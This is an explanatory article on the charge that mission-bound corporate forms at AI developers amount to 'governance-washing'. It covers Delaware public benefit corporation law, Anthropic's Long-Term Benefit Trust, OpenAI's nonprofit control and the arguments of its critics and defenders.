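# The governance-washing critique of AI developers' corporate structures

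## The corporate forms at issue and what "washing" means

The governance-washing critique is the charge that the corporate structures of some artificial intelligence (AI) developers make them look bound to a public mission but bind them very little. It mainly concerns three American companies. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit's board controlled and that capped investors' returns. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. An independent trust elects part of its board. xAI, founded by Elon Musk, adopted a similar legal form in Nevada and later gave it up.

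These are mission-bound forms, corporate structures that commit a company in its legal documents to a purpose besides profit. The law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, trace all three to worries about AI safety. Critics reply that the forms win the companies trust they have not earned. Defenders hold that the forms do constrain the companies, even if only to a limited degree. Other objectors have the opposite worry, that the forms give too much power to mission guardians, people who can overrule a company for the sake of its mission and do not answer to its investors.

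### How shareholders control an ordinary company

In an ordinary US corporation, the shareholders elect a board of directors, and the board appoints and oversees the chief executive, who runs the business. Shareholders can also remove directors and sue them for breaching their fiduciary duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. Anthropic points out in the post introducing its trust that only shareholders have these rights. Companies also often pay directors in shares. The main ways of holding a board accountable therefore all push it towards the shareholders' financial interests.

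Investors in young technology companies usually have more control than this. According to Fan and Nguyen, venture capital firms buy preferred shares, which commonly bring board seats and vetoes over major decisions, and as a group they often hold most of the votes. Through the board, they can dismiss the founders or sell the company. Fan and Nguyen cite one case in which a single venture firm ended up with 60% of a start-up and the founder with 3%.

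The rules of the arrangement are in the charter, or certificate of incorporation, which the company files with the state. To amend a charter in Delaware, the legal home of most large US companies, the board ordinarily proposes a change and the holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it, unless the charter requires a larger majority. A promise in a charter therefore lasts only as long as the people who can amend it want to keep it, or as long as someone else can veto a change. Much of the dispute over mission-bound forms is about whether anyone holds such a veto.

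Anthropic justifies departing from the default by pointing to externalities, the costs and benefits of a deal that fall on people who took no part in it. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but the general public cannot. The company expects the externalities of AI to be exceptionally large, from national security risks to economic disruption, and thinks the law does not yet deal with them adequately.

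### Four ways to tie a company to a mission

A nonprofit parent is a nonprofit organisation that controls a business. It has no shareholders and may not distribute profits to owners, and its directors typically choose their own successors. Investors in the business cannot vote to remove the parent's board. This is meant to stop them from replacing directors who put the mission ahead of returns. TIME reported in 2024 that OpenAI's directors had no fiduciary duty to increase profits for shareholders. However, the parent's control is only legal. The business still needs investors' money and employees' work, so either group can pressure the board without a vote.

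A profit cap limits the return an investor may receive, and everything above the limit goes to the nonprofit. Suppose an investor puts in $10 million under a tenfold cap, and the stake eventually yields $1 billion. The investor keeps $100 million and the nonprofit receives $900 million. The cap is meant to prevent a few investors from capturing an enormous windfall, and it also removes their reason to press for extra risk once they expect to reach it. Below the cap, they have the same incentives as any other investor, so a very high cap changes nothing until the company has succeeded on a very large scale.

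A public benefit corporation has shareholders who elect its directors, as an ordinary company does, but the directors must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The form exists to free boards from having to maximise profit and to protect them from shareholder lawsuits when they don't. Delaware introduced it in 2013. Since 2020, companies have been able to adopt or leave the form without the supermajority vote the state once required, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). Nevada calls its version a benefit corporation.

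A purpose trust holds property for a purpose rather than for particular people, so it lacks the beneficiaries who, in a conventional trust, can go to court if the trustees neglect their interests. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) is a purpose trust that holds the company's Class T shares, a special class that elects certain directors and carries no economic rights. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company.

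Anthropic added the Trust to address a gap it saw in the PBC form. PBC directors may weigh the public interest, but only shareholders can elect or dismiss them, and shareholders have reasons to prefer profit. The Trust is meant to keep investors from choosing the whole board. The board still makes the company's decisions, and how much power the trustees have depends on the Trust's terms, including one that lets large shareholder majorities override them.

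The four devices affect different parts of a company. PBC status changes what directors may do, a nonprofit parent or a trust changes who chooses them, and a profit cap changes how much investors can earn. A company can have one device without the rest, and a criticism of one may not apply to the others.

### What Delaware's balancing duty requires

The governing text is the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. Under section 365(a), the board must run the company so as to balance three sets of interests:

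- the stockholders' financial interests;
- the best interests of everyone whom the company's conduct materially affects;
- the specific public benefit, or benefits, that the company has named in its charter.

The duty is mandatory, but the section assigns no weights to the three interests and sets no minimum for any of them. On its face, the section allows a board to satisfy the duty by considering all three and then giving the shareholders nearly everything.

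Section 365(b) makes a balancing decision hard to challenge. A director satisfies the duties owed to the company and its stockholders if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Under the same subsection, directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of their interest in the stated benefit. Under section 365(c), unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict of interest who fails to balance has not acted in bad faith or disloyally for the purposes of personal liability and indemnification. Only stockholders above a minimum holding can sue over the balance.

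For example, suppose a PBC has finished training a model that would bring in $200 million over the next three months, but its safety staff want those three months for more tests. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel when TIME interviewed him in 2024, said that early release has a clear economic advantage, while longer testing gives more confidence that a launch is safe. If the board reads the staff's report, considers the lost revenue and delays the release, a shareholder who sues over the $200 million will probably fail.

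Suppose the same board reads the same report and releases the model the next morning, reasoning that the revenue will pay for future safety research. That decision is also informed and disinterested, and a person of sound judgment could approve it, so Section 365 protects the directors either way. Israel's own phrase for PBC status was "a flexibility, not a mandate".

This flexibility has some value, though perhaps less than it first appears. According to Cooley's summary, directors of a conventional Delaware company may consider other people's interests only if doing so advances the stockholders' financial interests. A conventional board could often meet that test when delaying a risky model, since a disastrous launch would bring lawsuits and lose customers. A PBC board's extra discretion is greatest when the harm would fall on outsiders without hurting the company financially. Catastrophic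 or widespread harms from AI may well fall into this category.

Delaware's courts had not ruled directly on the duties of PBC directors until 29 July 2026, when Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook decided *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) describes the case. Simmerman is one of the lawyers who helped design Anthropic's Trust. A private PBC needed money and negotiated a financing with two existing investors through an independent committee of its board. The deal gave the investors debt that would convert into shares and raise their holding from about 25% of the company to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued the committee, mainly alleging that it had not properly checked whether the market offered better terms.

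Cook dismissed the claims. Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders, under a doctrine dating from the 1986 *Revlon* case. Cook held that PBC directors instead aim to balance the three interests, and he applied the protection in section 365(b). He read its last condition as excluding only corporate waste, roughly a transaction so one-sided that no sensible business person would agree to it.

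The ruling is good authority on what PBC status permits a board to do. It gives much less guidance on what that status requires, because the shareholders in the case were complaining about money and nobody had asked the court to decide how much a board must do for its stated public benefit.

### From greenwashing to ethics-washing

People suspected companies of advertising virtues they lack long before AI, and the word for it came from the environmental movement. *A comprehensive guide to greenwashing phenomena, contexts, and trends* (Gatti, Conti and Seele, 2025) traces "greenwashing" to a 1986 essay by the American environmentalist Jay Westerveld. At a resort in Fiji, he had found a card asking guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the planet, while the hotel was expanding its buildings with little regard for the surroundings. He modelled the term on "whitewashing", and a 1996 book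 by Greer and Bruno on corporate environmentalism made it popular among activists.

Gatti and colleagues describe greenwashing as having two components, a misleading green message and an accusation that the message misleads. They place it in a moral grey zone short of outright fraud. Their account is a useful caution, because the word "washing" implies a judgment that the accusation alone does not establish.

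Environmental claims tend to concern things that outsiders can examine. McDonald's announced paper straws in 2018 as part of its commitment to the environment, and the following year a newspaper published an internal memo stating that the new straws, unlike the plastic ones they replaced, could not be recycled. A claim about governance is harder to check because the decisive documents may be private, and a constraint on profit-seeking becomes visible only when profit and mission conflict.

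The term "ethics-washing" entered technology policy in 2018. *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner 2018) credits it to a talk Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge that May. Wagner complained that governments and companies had begun to treat ethics as an easy substitute for regulation, making it "the new 'industry self-regulation'". He described a conference at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved and blamed the British government for a scandal in which DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis.

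Wagner proposed six minimum conditions for taking an ethical commitment seriously, rather than rejecting such commitments outright. Two of the conditions apply directly to corporate structures. The commitment must include a mechanism for independent external oversight, and it must state clearly what happens when it conflicts with existing legal rules.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger formally defined ethics-washing in March 2019, in slides for a meeting at the European Parliament. *AI at the Service of Society* (Metzinger, 2019) defines it as organising and cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, postpone, avoid, deter from or substitute for policy making or regulation. Metzinger was a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI, whose 52 members included 23 from companies and, by his count, only four philosophers. He objected that the group's guidelines no longer contained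 any non-negotiable red lines. In an op-ed the next month, from which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* prints extracts, he described such debates as "elegant public decorations" for an investment strategy. He nevertheless judged the guidelines the best in the world on their subject.

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warned that critics of ethics washing can also go wrong. Companies had used the language of ethics to support self-regulation and deregulation, and critics had responded by dismissing ethics altogether, which she called ethics bashing. Critics of corporate forms could make the same mistake if they conclude from one weak PBC that no legal structure can ever bind a company.

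Wagner and Metzinger were writing about debates and guidelines that had no legal force. Mission-bound forms consist of charters, share classes and trust agreements, which courts can enforce. Critics of these forms therefore have to show that the legal instruments have little effect, based on a close reading of their terms and on how they are used. They cannot simply object that the companies offer ethics in place of law.

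Few critics of AI companies use the word "governance-washing". They more often write "ethics-washing", "impact-washing" or "safety-washing". For instance, when OpenAI planned to turn its business into a PBC in 2024, the entrepreneur and lecturer Melanie Rieback warned in Pioneers Post's *Is OpenAI impact washing by becoming a public benefit corporation* that companies might use Delaware's law to "impact wash" their reputations. Governance-washing is the narrower term for cases like this one, in which a company may use its corporate structure itself to improve its reputation.

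### Decoupling, or how a rule can exist and do nothing

Organisation theory has a more neutral term than "washing" for a gap between an organisation's formal structure and its daily work, which it calls decoupling. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because society regards them as proper, and then keep their daily work largely separate from those structures. The structure brings legitimacy whether or not it changes the work.

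Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds of decoupling in 2012. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation has a rule and does not follow it. In means–ends decoupling, it follows the rule, but the rule does little for the goal that justified it. A trust that had the right to elect directors but left the seats empty would be an example of the first. If the trust instead filled every seat on time, but with directors who voted exactly as investors' nominees would, the company would have complied fully without any benefit to its mission. An outsider can detect the empty seats from a list of directors, but detecting the second failure requires knowing what the board discussed and what it would otherwise have done.

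Decoupling can occur without dishonesty, which is the term's main advantage over "washing". Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade make a similar choice in *How Can We Know if You are Serious*, a 2025 study of company ethics offices. They found that academic definitions of ethics-washing typically describe an organisation that signals a commitment to ethics which its intentions or behaviour do not sufficiently match. They chose to focus on behaviour because outsiders can observe it.

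The paper's main example is an advisory council on AI that Google announced in March 2019 and dissolved nine days later. Its unpaid outside members were to meet four times a year and give advice that Google's developers were free to ignore. The council had no power, however thoughtful its members might have been, and the paper attributes this to its place in the organisation. It argues that an office has power only if it can influence decisions elsewhere in the company and the company could not easily do without it. Even an office with power can be part of ethics-washing, the paper adds, if the company sets its principles aside whenever they become inconvenient. A test of a mission-bound form therefore has to cover both its legal powers and how they are used under pressure.

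### Three accusations in one word

Critics who accuse an AI company of washing may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one does not establish another.

The most serious charge is that the founders meant to mislead. Metzinger's definition is of this type, since it depends on the purpose for which people organise a debate. Evidence for the charge has to show that, when the founders adopted the form, they expected the constraint to fail or planned to remove it. It could come from emails, drafts or board minutes of the time, or from sworn testimony. Later conduct is weak evidence of earlier intent, because people who sincerely accept a constraint may regret it once more money is at stake.

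A critic can instead leave motives aside and claim that the structure does not constrain the company. Much of the evidence for this is in the charter, the shareholder agreements, any trust agreement and the relevant statute, which determine who can override a mission guardian and who can go to court. The record of decisions matters too, because a guardian may never use its strong powers, and executives may avoid decisions that would prompt a guardian to use even modest ones. A single costly decision that the company would not have made without the structure would refute the strong form of the claim.

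Critics sometimes read too much into the lack of such a decision. Anthropic expects public benefit and commercial success to align in most daily business, and it designed its Trust mainly for extreme events. An empty structure and a sound but untested one would both go years without a visible intervention. It is therefore hard for outsiders to tell whether a structure is empty, which gives companies a reason to publish their documents if they want people to believe them.

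The remaining claim is that the form once bound the company but somebody later weakened it. The evidence for this is a comparison of dated versions of the same documents, together with some sign that the earlier version had force. Weakening alone is not washing, because a company that openly drops a constraint may have broken a promise but no longer claims credit for keeping it. The charge of washing fits when the company still presents itself as bound, or lets the constraint lapse without telling those who relied on it.

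A critic cannot consistently claim that a provision never bound anybody and that the same provision was later weakened. Which claim is right affects the remedy. If the form never had any force, better drafting or outside regulation has to supply what was missing, whereas a form that worked until its owners removed it mainly needed protection against amendment.

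## The charge: mission-bound forms buy reputation and bind little

Critics of mission-bound forms include business academics, human rights advocates, AI safety campaigners and two former OpenAI directors. Few of them set out the whole case, but their complaints fit together into one argument with three premises:

- A mission-bound form earns a company the trust of the public, regulators, staff and customers.
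- The people whom the form should restrain can loosen it, or nobody outside the company can enforce it.
- Nobody can point to a costly decision that the company made because of the form.

If all three are true, the form mainly improves the company's reputation, because the company gets credit for accepting a constraint but gives up little.

The charge depends mainly on its premise about control. A sound structure would also earn trust and, if still untested, would have no costly decision to show either. It differs from an empty structure in who can change its terms and who can enforce them.

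### How much trust the form itself earns

Marquis (2025), a professor of management at Cambridge, makes the boldest claim about trust. In *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, a commentary for Project Syndicate, he calls AI companies' use of PBC status "a wildly successful form of ethics-washing". He argues that the status signals virtue to regulators and the public, which helps the companies avoid closer oversight of their daily practices. He offers no measure of this success, such as a poll or a regulator's statement.

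Press coverage gives the claim some support. In July 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* called it remarkable that Anthropic's founders were ceding control of their board to experts who would help keep them ethical. Anthropic had not published the Trust's full terms, so it received this credit before outsiders could check how much control the founders were giving up. The same month, Calcalist's *Can AI Public Benefit Corporations truly serve the public?* called PBC status "a nice branding idea". The article was about Inflection AI, another PBC, which had just raised $1.3 billion a year after its founding. Neither article shows that anyone invested in a company because of its legal form.

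The form can even be a liability with investors and customers. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients spent the weekend asking its general counsel whether the same could happen there. TIME reports that he told all of them it could not. Anthropic therefore has to persuade the public that its trustees are strong and investors that they are not dangerous, and these messages are in tension, though they may both be true.

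*The MisAnthropic Statement* made a much broader accusation on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq. It accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges. At least 80 prominent researchers, executives and academics signed it, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They included campaigners for slower AI development and entrepreneurs who want it to go faster. Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, attributed this range of signatories partly to the statement's vagueness.

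The statement does not mention corporate form. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) traces the complaint about weakened pledges to Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, its voluntary rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the company dropped the policy's unilateral promise not to proceed without certain safeguards. Exame describes the policy, rather than the charter or the Trust, as the main symbol of Anthropic's commitment to safety. The statement is good evidence that critics think a safety reputation has commercial value, but it does not show how much of that reputation comes from the company's structure. Critics of the structure can still cite the episode, since neither the Trust nor the PBC duty prevented the change.

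### Who can loosen the constraint, and who can enforce it

Marquis bases his case about control on Delaware's PBC law, which does not require companies to set measurable goals for their public benefit or submit to an independent assessment. They must report on the benefit every two years, but they don't have to make the findings public. He calls shareholders' right to sue a hollow remedy, because the harms of AI tend to be diffuse and slow and to fall on people who own no shares.

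Andrew Kassoy, who helped write benefit corporation legislation, adds that companies choose their own measurements for these reports. Pioneers Post quotes him contrasting this with the annual audited accounts that most mainstream companies produce. Melanie Rieback blames Delaware's 2020 amendments, which let shareholders sue over the public benefit only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in certain listed companies, shares worth at least $2 million. She thinks the change protects chief executives from the investors who would hold them to their social commitments.

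Luke Fletcher, a lawyer whom Pioneers Post also interviewed, partly disagrees. He reads the amendments as clarifying that PBC directors run no greater legal risk than other directors, and thinks it is misguided to call the form a safe harbour for management. He expected PBC status to require OpenAI's directors to make at least some effort to reduce social harm, but he also expected a weaker commitment than the nonprofit structure had imposed. He took OpenAI as proof that powerful people can rewrite even a firmly entrenched constitution.

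The statute supports Marquis's argument better than the examples in his commentary do. He discusses xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic as PBCs, but by July 2025 xAI had already dropped its benefit status without announcing it, and OpenAI had only announced a plan to convert. He does not discuss the Trust at Anthropic, the one remaining example, so his argument is strongest against PBC status on its own. His mistake about xAI does illustrate his point about opacity, since even a scholar writing about the form had not noticed that a company had dropped it.

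In a 2024 post for AI Lab Watch, his site on the safety practices of AI developers, Zach Stein-Perlman noted that Anthropic had not said how large a majority of stockholders it would take to override the trustees. He concluded that the company had not publicly shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked, though he allowed that the Trust might turn out to be strong.

Stein-Perlman also pointed out that stockholders might never have to use their power. If the trustees know that stockholders can override them, they may avoid any step that would provoke an override. The public record would then show no conflict, just as it would if the trustees and stockholders agreed.

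Anthropic's structure has changed since then. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the company's October 2026 filing for an initial public offering (IPO), says the Trust will control a majority of board seats. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds the Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The filing calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

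The Guardrails Alliance objected to this founder control in October 2026. The arrangement shifts influence from outside investors, who were Stein-Perlman's main concern, to people who run the company and hold equity in it. The Straits Times reports, however, that they have pledged 80% of that equity to charity. If the mission is supposed to restrain Anthropic's leaders as well as its investors, founder control supports the critics' premise.

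A structure is empty only if the people it should restrain can change or ignore it and nobody independent of them can do anything about it. Critics often argue for only one half of this control premise, but their argument needs both. If executives can vote to weaken a form but a state official can block them, the form still binds them as long as the official is willing to act. A form that no outsider can sue to enforce can also bind if independent trustees can replace the directors and nobody can remove the trustees.

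OpenAI's old structure did not clearly meet that description, and some of its defenders were critics of the company. BusinessLIVE's *Opponent of OpenAI restructuring raises concerns about revamped plan* (2025) describes a letter that members of the group Not For Private Gain sent to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in May 2025. They wrote that OpenAI's existing business had to put its mission above investors' interests and that the planned public benefit corporation would not have to. They added that the attorneys general drew their enforcement powers solely from the nonprofit's authority, which the plan would reduce. Their complaint makes sense only if the old structure constrained the company to some degree.

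### The missing costly decision

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman, who returned as chief executive within days. In *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board* (2024), they recall joining the board in the cautious hope that OpenAI's structure could become a model for responsible development. They argue that if any company could have governed itself, it was OpenAI, but they conclude that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

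This objection is more fundamental than the ones about Delaware law. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive and used it, but pressure from investors and employees then reversed the decision. If that pressure is why the structure failed, better drafting would not have prevented the failure.

OpenAI's case is weaker evidence about every other company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew the opposite lesson, telling TIME that the episode made him feel his company's checks and balances were the right approach. Toner and McCauley were also parties to the dispute, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board afterwards, rejected their account.

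The dismissal is also a problem for the critics' third premise, because it was a costly decision that an ordinary board answerable to investors would have been much less likely to make. Critics therefore have to make the weaker claim that no costly decision has *lasted*.

The charge needs a different qualification for Anthropic. In October 2026 Amodei answered a critic, Nathan Calvin, with a list of choices that he said showed the company's commitment, including delaying the Mythos model, aggressively filtering biological content, refusing to sell to companies based in China and clashing with the US Department of War. Zvi Mowshowitz, often a severe critic of the company, accepts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that these choices came at substantial cost. But founders who cared about safety might have made the same choices in an ordinary corporation, so the list does not show that the Trust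 or the PBC duty made a difference.

Much of the disagreement is about who should bear the burden of proof. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post argued that few governance structures work well, so outsiders should expect a mediocre one until they see good evidence to the contrary. The commenter added that a company does not deserve the benefit of the doubt just because such evidence is hard to produce. This is a sensible rule for an investor or legislator deciding how far to rely on a structure, but it does not justify concluding that the structure is empty.

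### Whether a credible form weakens the case for law

Several critics claim that a credible-looking corporate form not only deceives people but also makes governments less likely to regulate. A legislator who believes that a company already answers to a public mission has less reason to push for rules that bind it. The company's lobbyists can also cite the form to argue that a new rule is unnecessary. This would harm even people who had never heard of the company, because they would go without the protection of a law.

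Rhodri Davies, who directs the think tank Why Philanthropy Matters, told Pioneers Post in 2024 that PBC status could give OpenAI an argument against wider regulation. De Brún and Satija, in *Big Tech's big lie*, go further and describe PBCs as the technology industry's latest attempt to evade state regulation. They cite the history of online services that collect personal data, whose owners built an intrusive business while presenting themselves as benign. The comparison is a reason for suspicion, but it is little evidence about corporate form, since those companies looked benign without a special legal structure.

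Direct evidence would be a legislator citing a company's structure as a reason to regulate less, or a company making that argument when lobbying. Marquis gives no such example, and Davies was describing a possibility.

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required companies to test AI for harm to society. It was the best-known defeat for AI regulation in that period. According to Pioneers Post, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. Google and Meta have conventional structures, so large developers can evidently fight a law without a mission-bound form, and the veto doesn't show that having one helps.

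Anthropic's record on AI legislation is mixed. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit that signed and publicised the November 2026 statement, accuses the company of resisting that California bill, SB 1047, as well as New York's RAISE Act and the proposed AEGIS Act. Exame finds the history more complicated. Anthropic proposed changes to SB 1047 and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it never formally endorsed the bill. In 2025 it publicly supported SB 53, a California law on safety transparency. The Center replies that Anthropic supports rules it can already meet and resists those that would limit its plans.

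This suggests a subtler version of the displacement claim, in which a trusted company welcomes regulation and influences its content. In autumn 2026, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices leaked, and critics objected that it would override too much state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, replied that Congress should override state law on AI safety only if it passes a very strong federal standard, and promised to revise the wording. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, judged that the draft fell far short of that standard.

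Some of Anthropic's opponents complain of too much regulation. In a hostile opinion piece, *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, Wilcox (2026) accuses the company of using frightening predictions to obtain rules that would handicap its competitors. He and the Center for AI Safety disagree about the direction of Anthropic's influence, but both assume that its safety message gives it some. Neither shows that the PBC form or the Trust adds to that influence.

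OpenAI's mission-bound form increased legal oversight of the company. Because a nonprofit controlled it, two attorneys general had authority over its restructuring that they would have lacked over an ordinary start-up. BusinessLIVE reports that criticism and legal challenges led OpenAI to drop its plan to end the nonprofit's control. The displacement claim is plausible for a bare PBC, which gives officials no comparable authority, but so far it is conjecture.

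### Bad faith or bad design

The critics also disagree about whether anyone meant to deceive. The activist Holly Elmore takes the harshest view in *Anthropic delenda est*. She calls Anthropic perhaps the most insidious AI company because it has spread the idea that superintelligence can be safe as long as Anthropic builds it. She calls this "safety washing". She objects to the whole enterprise, so no improvement to the Trust could answer her objection.

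Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, accuses Anthropic's leaders of saying different things to different audiences. He told The National that they publicly warn that self-improving AI could cause human extinction, but privately boast to prospective investors that it is their competitive advantage. But Anthropic made much the same boast in its IPO filing, which, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next, and presented this as a potential competitive advantage. Anthropic may be reckless, but it is hardly hiding the contradiction if it publishes both the warning and the boast. Tegmark's charge also does not concern what the founders expected of the Trust when they created it.

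The tech ethicist James Gauci, speaking to Pioneers Post, compared OpenAI to a lighthouse that now stands empty, then added that the lighthouse may never have existed. He cited Altman's career as an investor and the departure of safety staff, but neither shows whether OpenAI abandoned a real commitment or never had one.

Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic could publish the Trust agreement, or even just the percentages in it, with little downside, so he suspected that the details would look bad. That is a reasonable suspicion about why Anthropic kept the terms private in 2024, but it is not evidence that the founders designed the Trust to fail. Toner and McCauley do not allege bad faith. In a passage that TIME quotes, they applaud the industry's genuine efforts at responsibility but argue that self-regulation will be unenforceable "even with the best of intentions".

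### Publish, reform or regulate

These diagnoses lead to different remedies. Stein-Perlman asked Anthropic to publish the Trust agreement, explain how its terms could change and commit to announcing any changes. Failing that, he suggested an auditor could read the agreement and publish an assessment. He did not ask for the Trust to have more power, and he accepted that other groups might need some power over it. Publishing the agreement would be easy and would let outsiders judge the structure, but it would not strengthen a weak one.

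Anthropic has since disclosed considerably more. Its IPO filing describes the share classes and the make-up of the board, though the company disclosed these as part of going public rather than in response to critics. It also released a 20-page Public Benefit Report in October 2026, which Davis discusses in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*. The report partly answers the complaint that PBCs can keep their reports private, but not Kassoy's complaint that companies choose their own measurements.

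Marquis wants states to rewrite the PBC laws themselves. He calls the form a promising tool and would require each company to do the following:

- write specific, measurable and time-bound goals into its governing documents, and tie staff bonuses and promotion to them;
- appoint directors with verifiable expertise in AI ethics, safety and social impact;
- give a chief ethics officer the authority to halt or reshape products;
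- publish detailed annual reports, which independent experts would audit.

Such a law would give courts and auditors something definite to check. Its main weakness is that PBC status is voluntary. A company that found the new duties too expensive could give up the status or incorporate in another state, and the companies most willing to stay would probably be those that needed the law least. The proposal could still reduce governance-washing, since a company that left would lose the right to call itself a PBC.

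Toner and McCauley want governments to regulate AI companies directly. Toner has also called for incident-reporting systems and for outside auditors, so that companies "aren't just grading their own homework", according to OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI board member calls for audits of top AI companies*. Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, argues from the history of earlier transformative technologies that external regulation remains essential when companies pursue profit through AI, and warns against letting corporations undermine it.

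Direct regulation is not voluntary. It can cover Google and Meta as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, and a company cannot escape it by amending its charter. But it is politically difficult to enact. Marquis turned to state corporate law because he saw no prospect of federal oversight under the Trump administration, and California's veto had shown that a state might also refuse to regulate.

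## The defence: limited constraints that are still real

Defenders of mission-bound forms rarely claim that the forms guarantee anything. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 post for Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum, write that Anthropic regards its Trust as "a kind of modest experiment". All three have an interest in the Trust's reputation because they helped design and draft it as Anthropic's outside counsel. Morley teaches at Yale Law School, and Berger and Simmerman are partners at Wilson Sonsini, a law firm whose lawyers are also listed on the cover of Anthropic's IPO filing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

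### A modest experiment with an override

Morley and colleagues start from two beliefs held by Anthropic's founders. One is that laws and norms do not yet limit AI companies as they limit the makers of other powerful technologies. The other is that a company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. The Trust therefore had to commit the company to its mission while still letting investors make a profit.

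Much of the design gives the trustees power while limiting it. Anthropic chose the first trustees, but the trustees choose their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. A nonprofit hospital's directors choose their successors in much the same way. Each trustee serves for one year at a time, so the others regularly reconsider the appointment. Trustees may request any information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, but the company may refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense.

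The 2023 terms allowed three ways of materially changing the arrangement:

- the trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change;
- the trustees and the directors could agree on one, until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board;
- a supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees.

Morley and colleagues describe the stockholders' power to act alone as a failsafe against the trustees. Trustees who choose their own successors could make a serious mistake, and without an override nobody could correct them. The required supermajority grows as the company gains experience and its technology becomes more powerful. Anthropic gives a similar explanation, adding that it is "rare to get something like this right on the first try" and that it was not yet ready to offer the Trust as an example to others.

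Anthropic described itself as empiricist about the Trust, but did not say in its post what result would count as failure or who would judge. This weakens the account, because a company that experiments on its own governance without deciding in advance how to measure the results can describe almost any outcome as a useful lesson.

Stockholders can also use the failsafe when the trustees have made no mistake. As Morley and colleagues describe it, stockholders need only enough votes, and do not have to show that the trustees broke the Trust's terms or misread its purpose. They could therefore use it against trustees who had protected the public at the stockholders' expense. The lawyers acknowledge that the failsafe "safeguards the interests of stockholders".

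Calling the Trust a modest experiment lowers what its defenders have to prove, because nobody can refute a modest claim by finding imperfections. But it should also lower the credit the company takes for the Trust. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, complained that Anthropic sometimes calls the Trust an experiment but mostly cites it as a reason to expect safety to come before profit.

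### OpenAI's argument from capital

OpenAI defends its structure mainly by arguing that it helps the company raise money. In May 2025, it announced that its nonprofit would keep control of the business, which would become a PBC with the same mission (OpenAI, 2025). The nonprofit would also become a large shareholder, which would give it more resources.

O'Brien and Beaty (2025), in *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*, report Altman's case for the plan, which also removed the cap on profits. He argued that demand for AI tools had exceeded the company's expectations, and that easier access to capital would help it do what normal companies do, such as acquiring other businesses. The underlying argument is that OpenAI must build advanced AI to make it benefit humanity, that building it takes enormous sums, and that a more familiar structure will attract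 the money.

Altman conceded that "a fully normal company" might find it even easier to raise money, but he thought the plan was "well over the bar" for fundraising. He said he was happy to do without investors who did not care about the mission. If he was right, OpenAI was keeping a constraint that some investors would have preferred it to drop.

This argument sets no obvious limit on which constraints a company can remove. Investors object most to the constraints that could cost them most, so a company that removes whatever hinders fundraising will tend to remove its strongest constraints first. OpenAI gave up the profit cap and kept the nonprofit's control. Bret Taylor, who chaired the nonprofit's board, said that the nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors and that they would probably be the same people as its own board at first. If the same people sit on both boards, they are overseeing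 themselves, and the second board adds little scrutiny.

When former employees objected to an earlier version of the plan, a spokesperson told Fortune that the nonprofit "will be strengthened". A nonprofit becomes richer when it holds more shares, but it gains power over the business only if those shares carry votes it lacked before.

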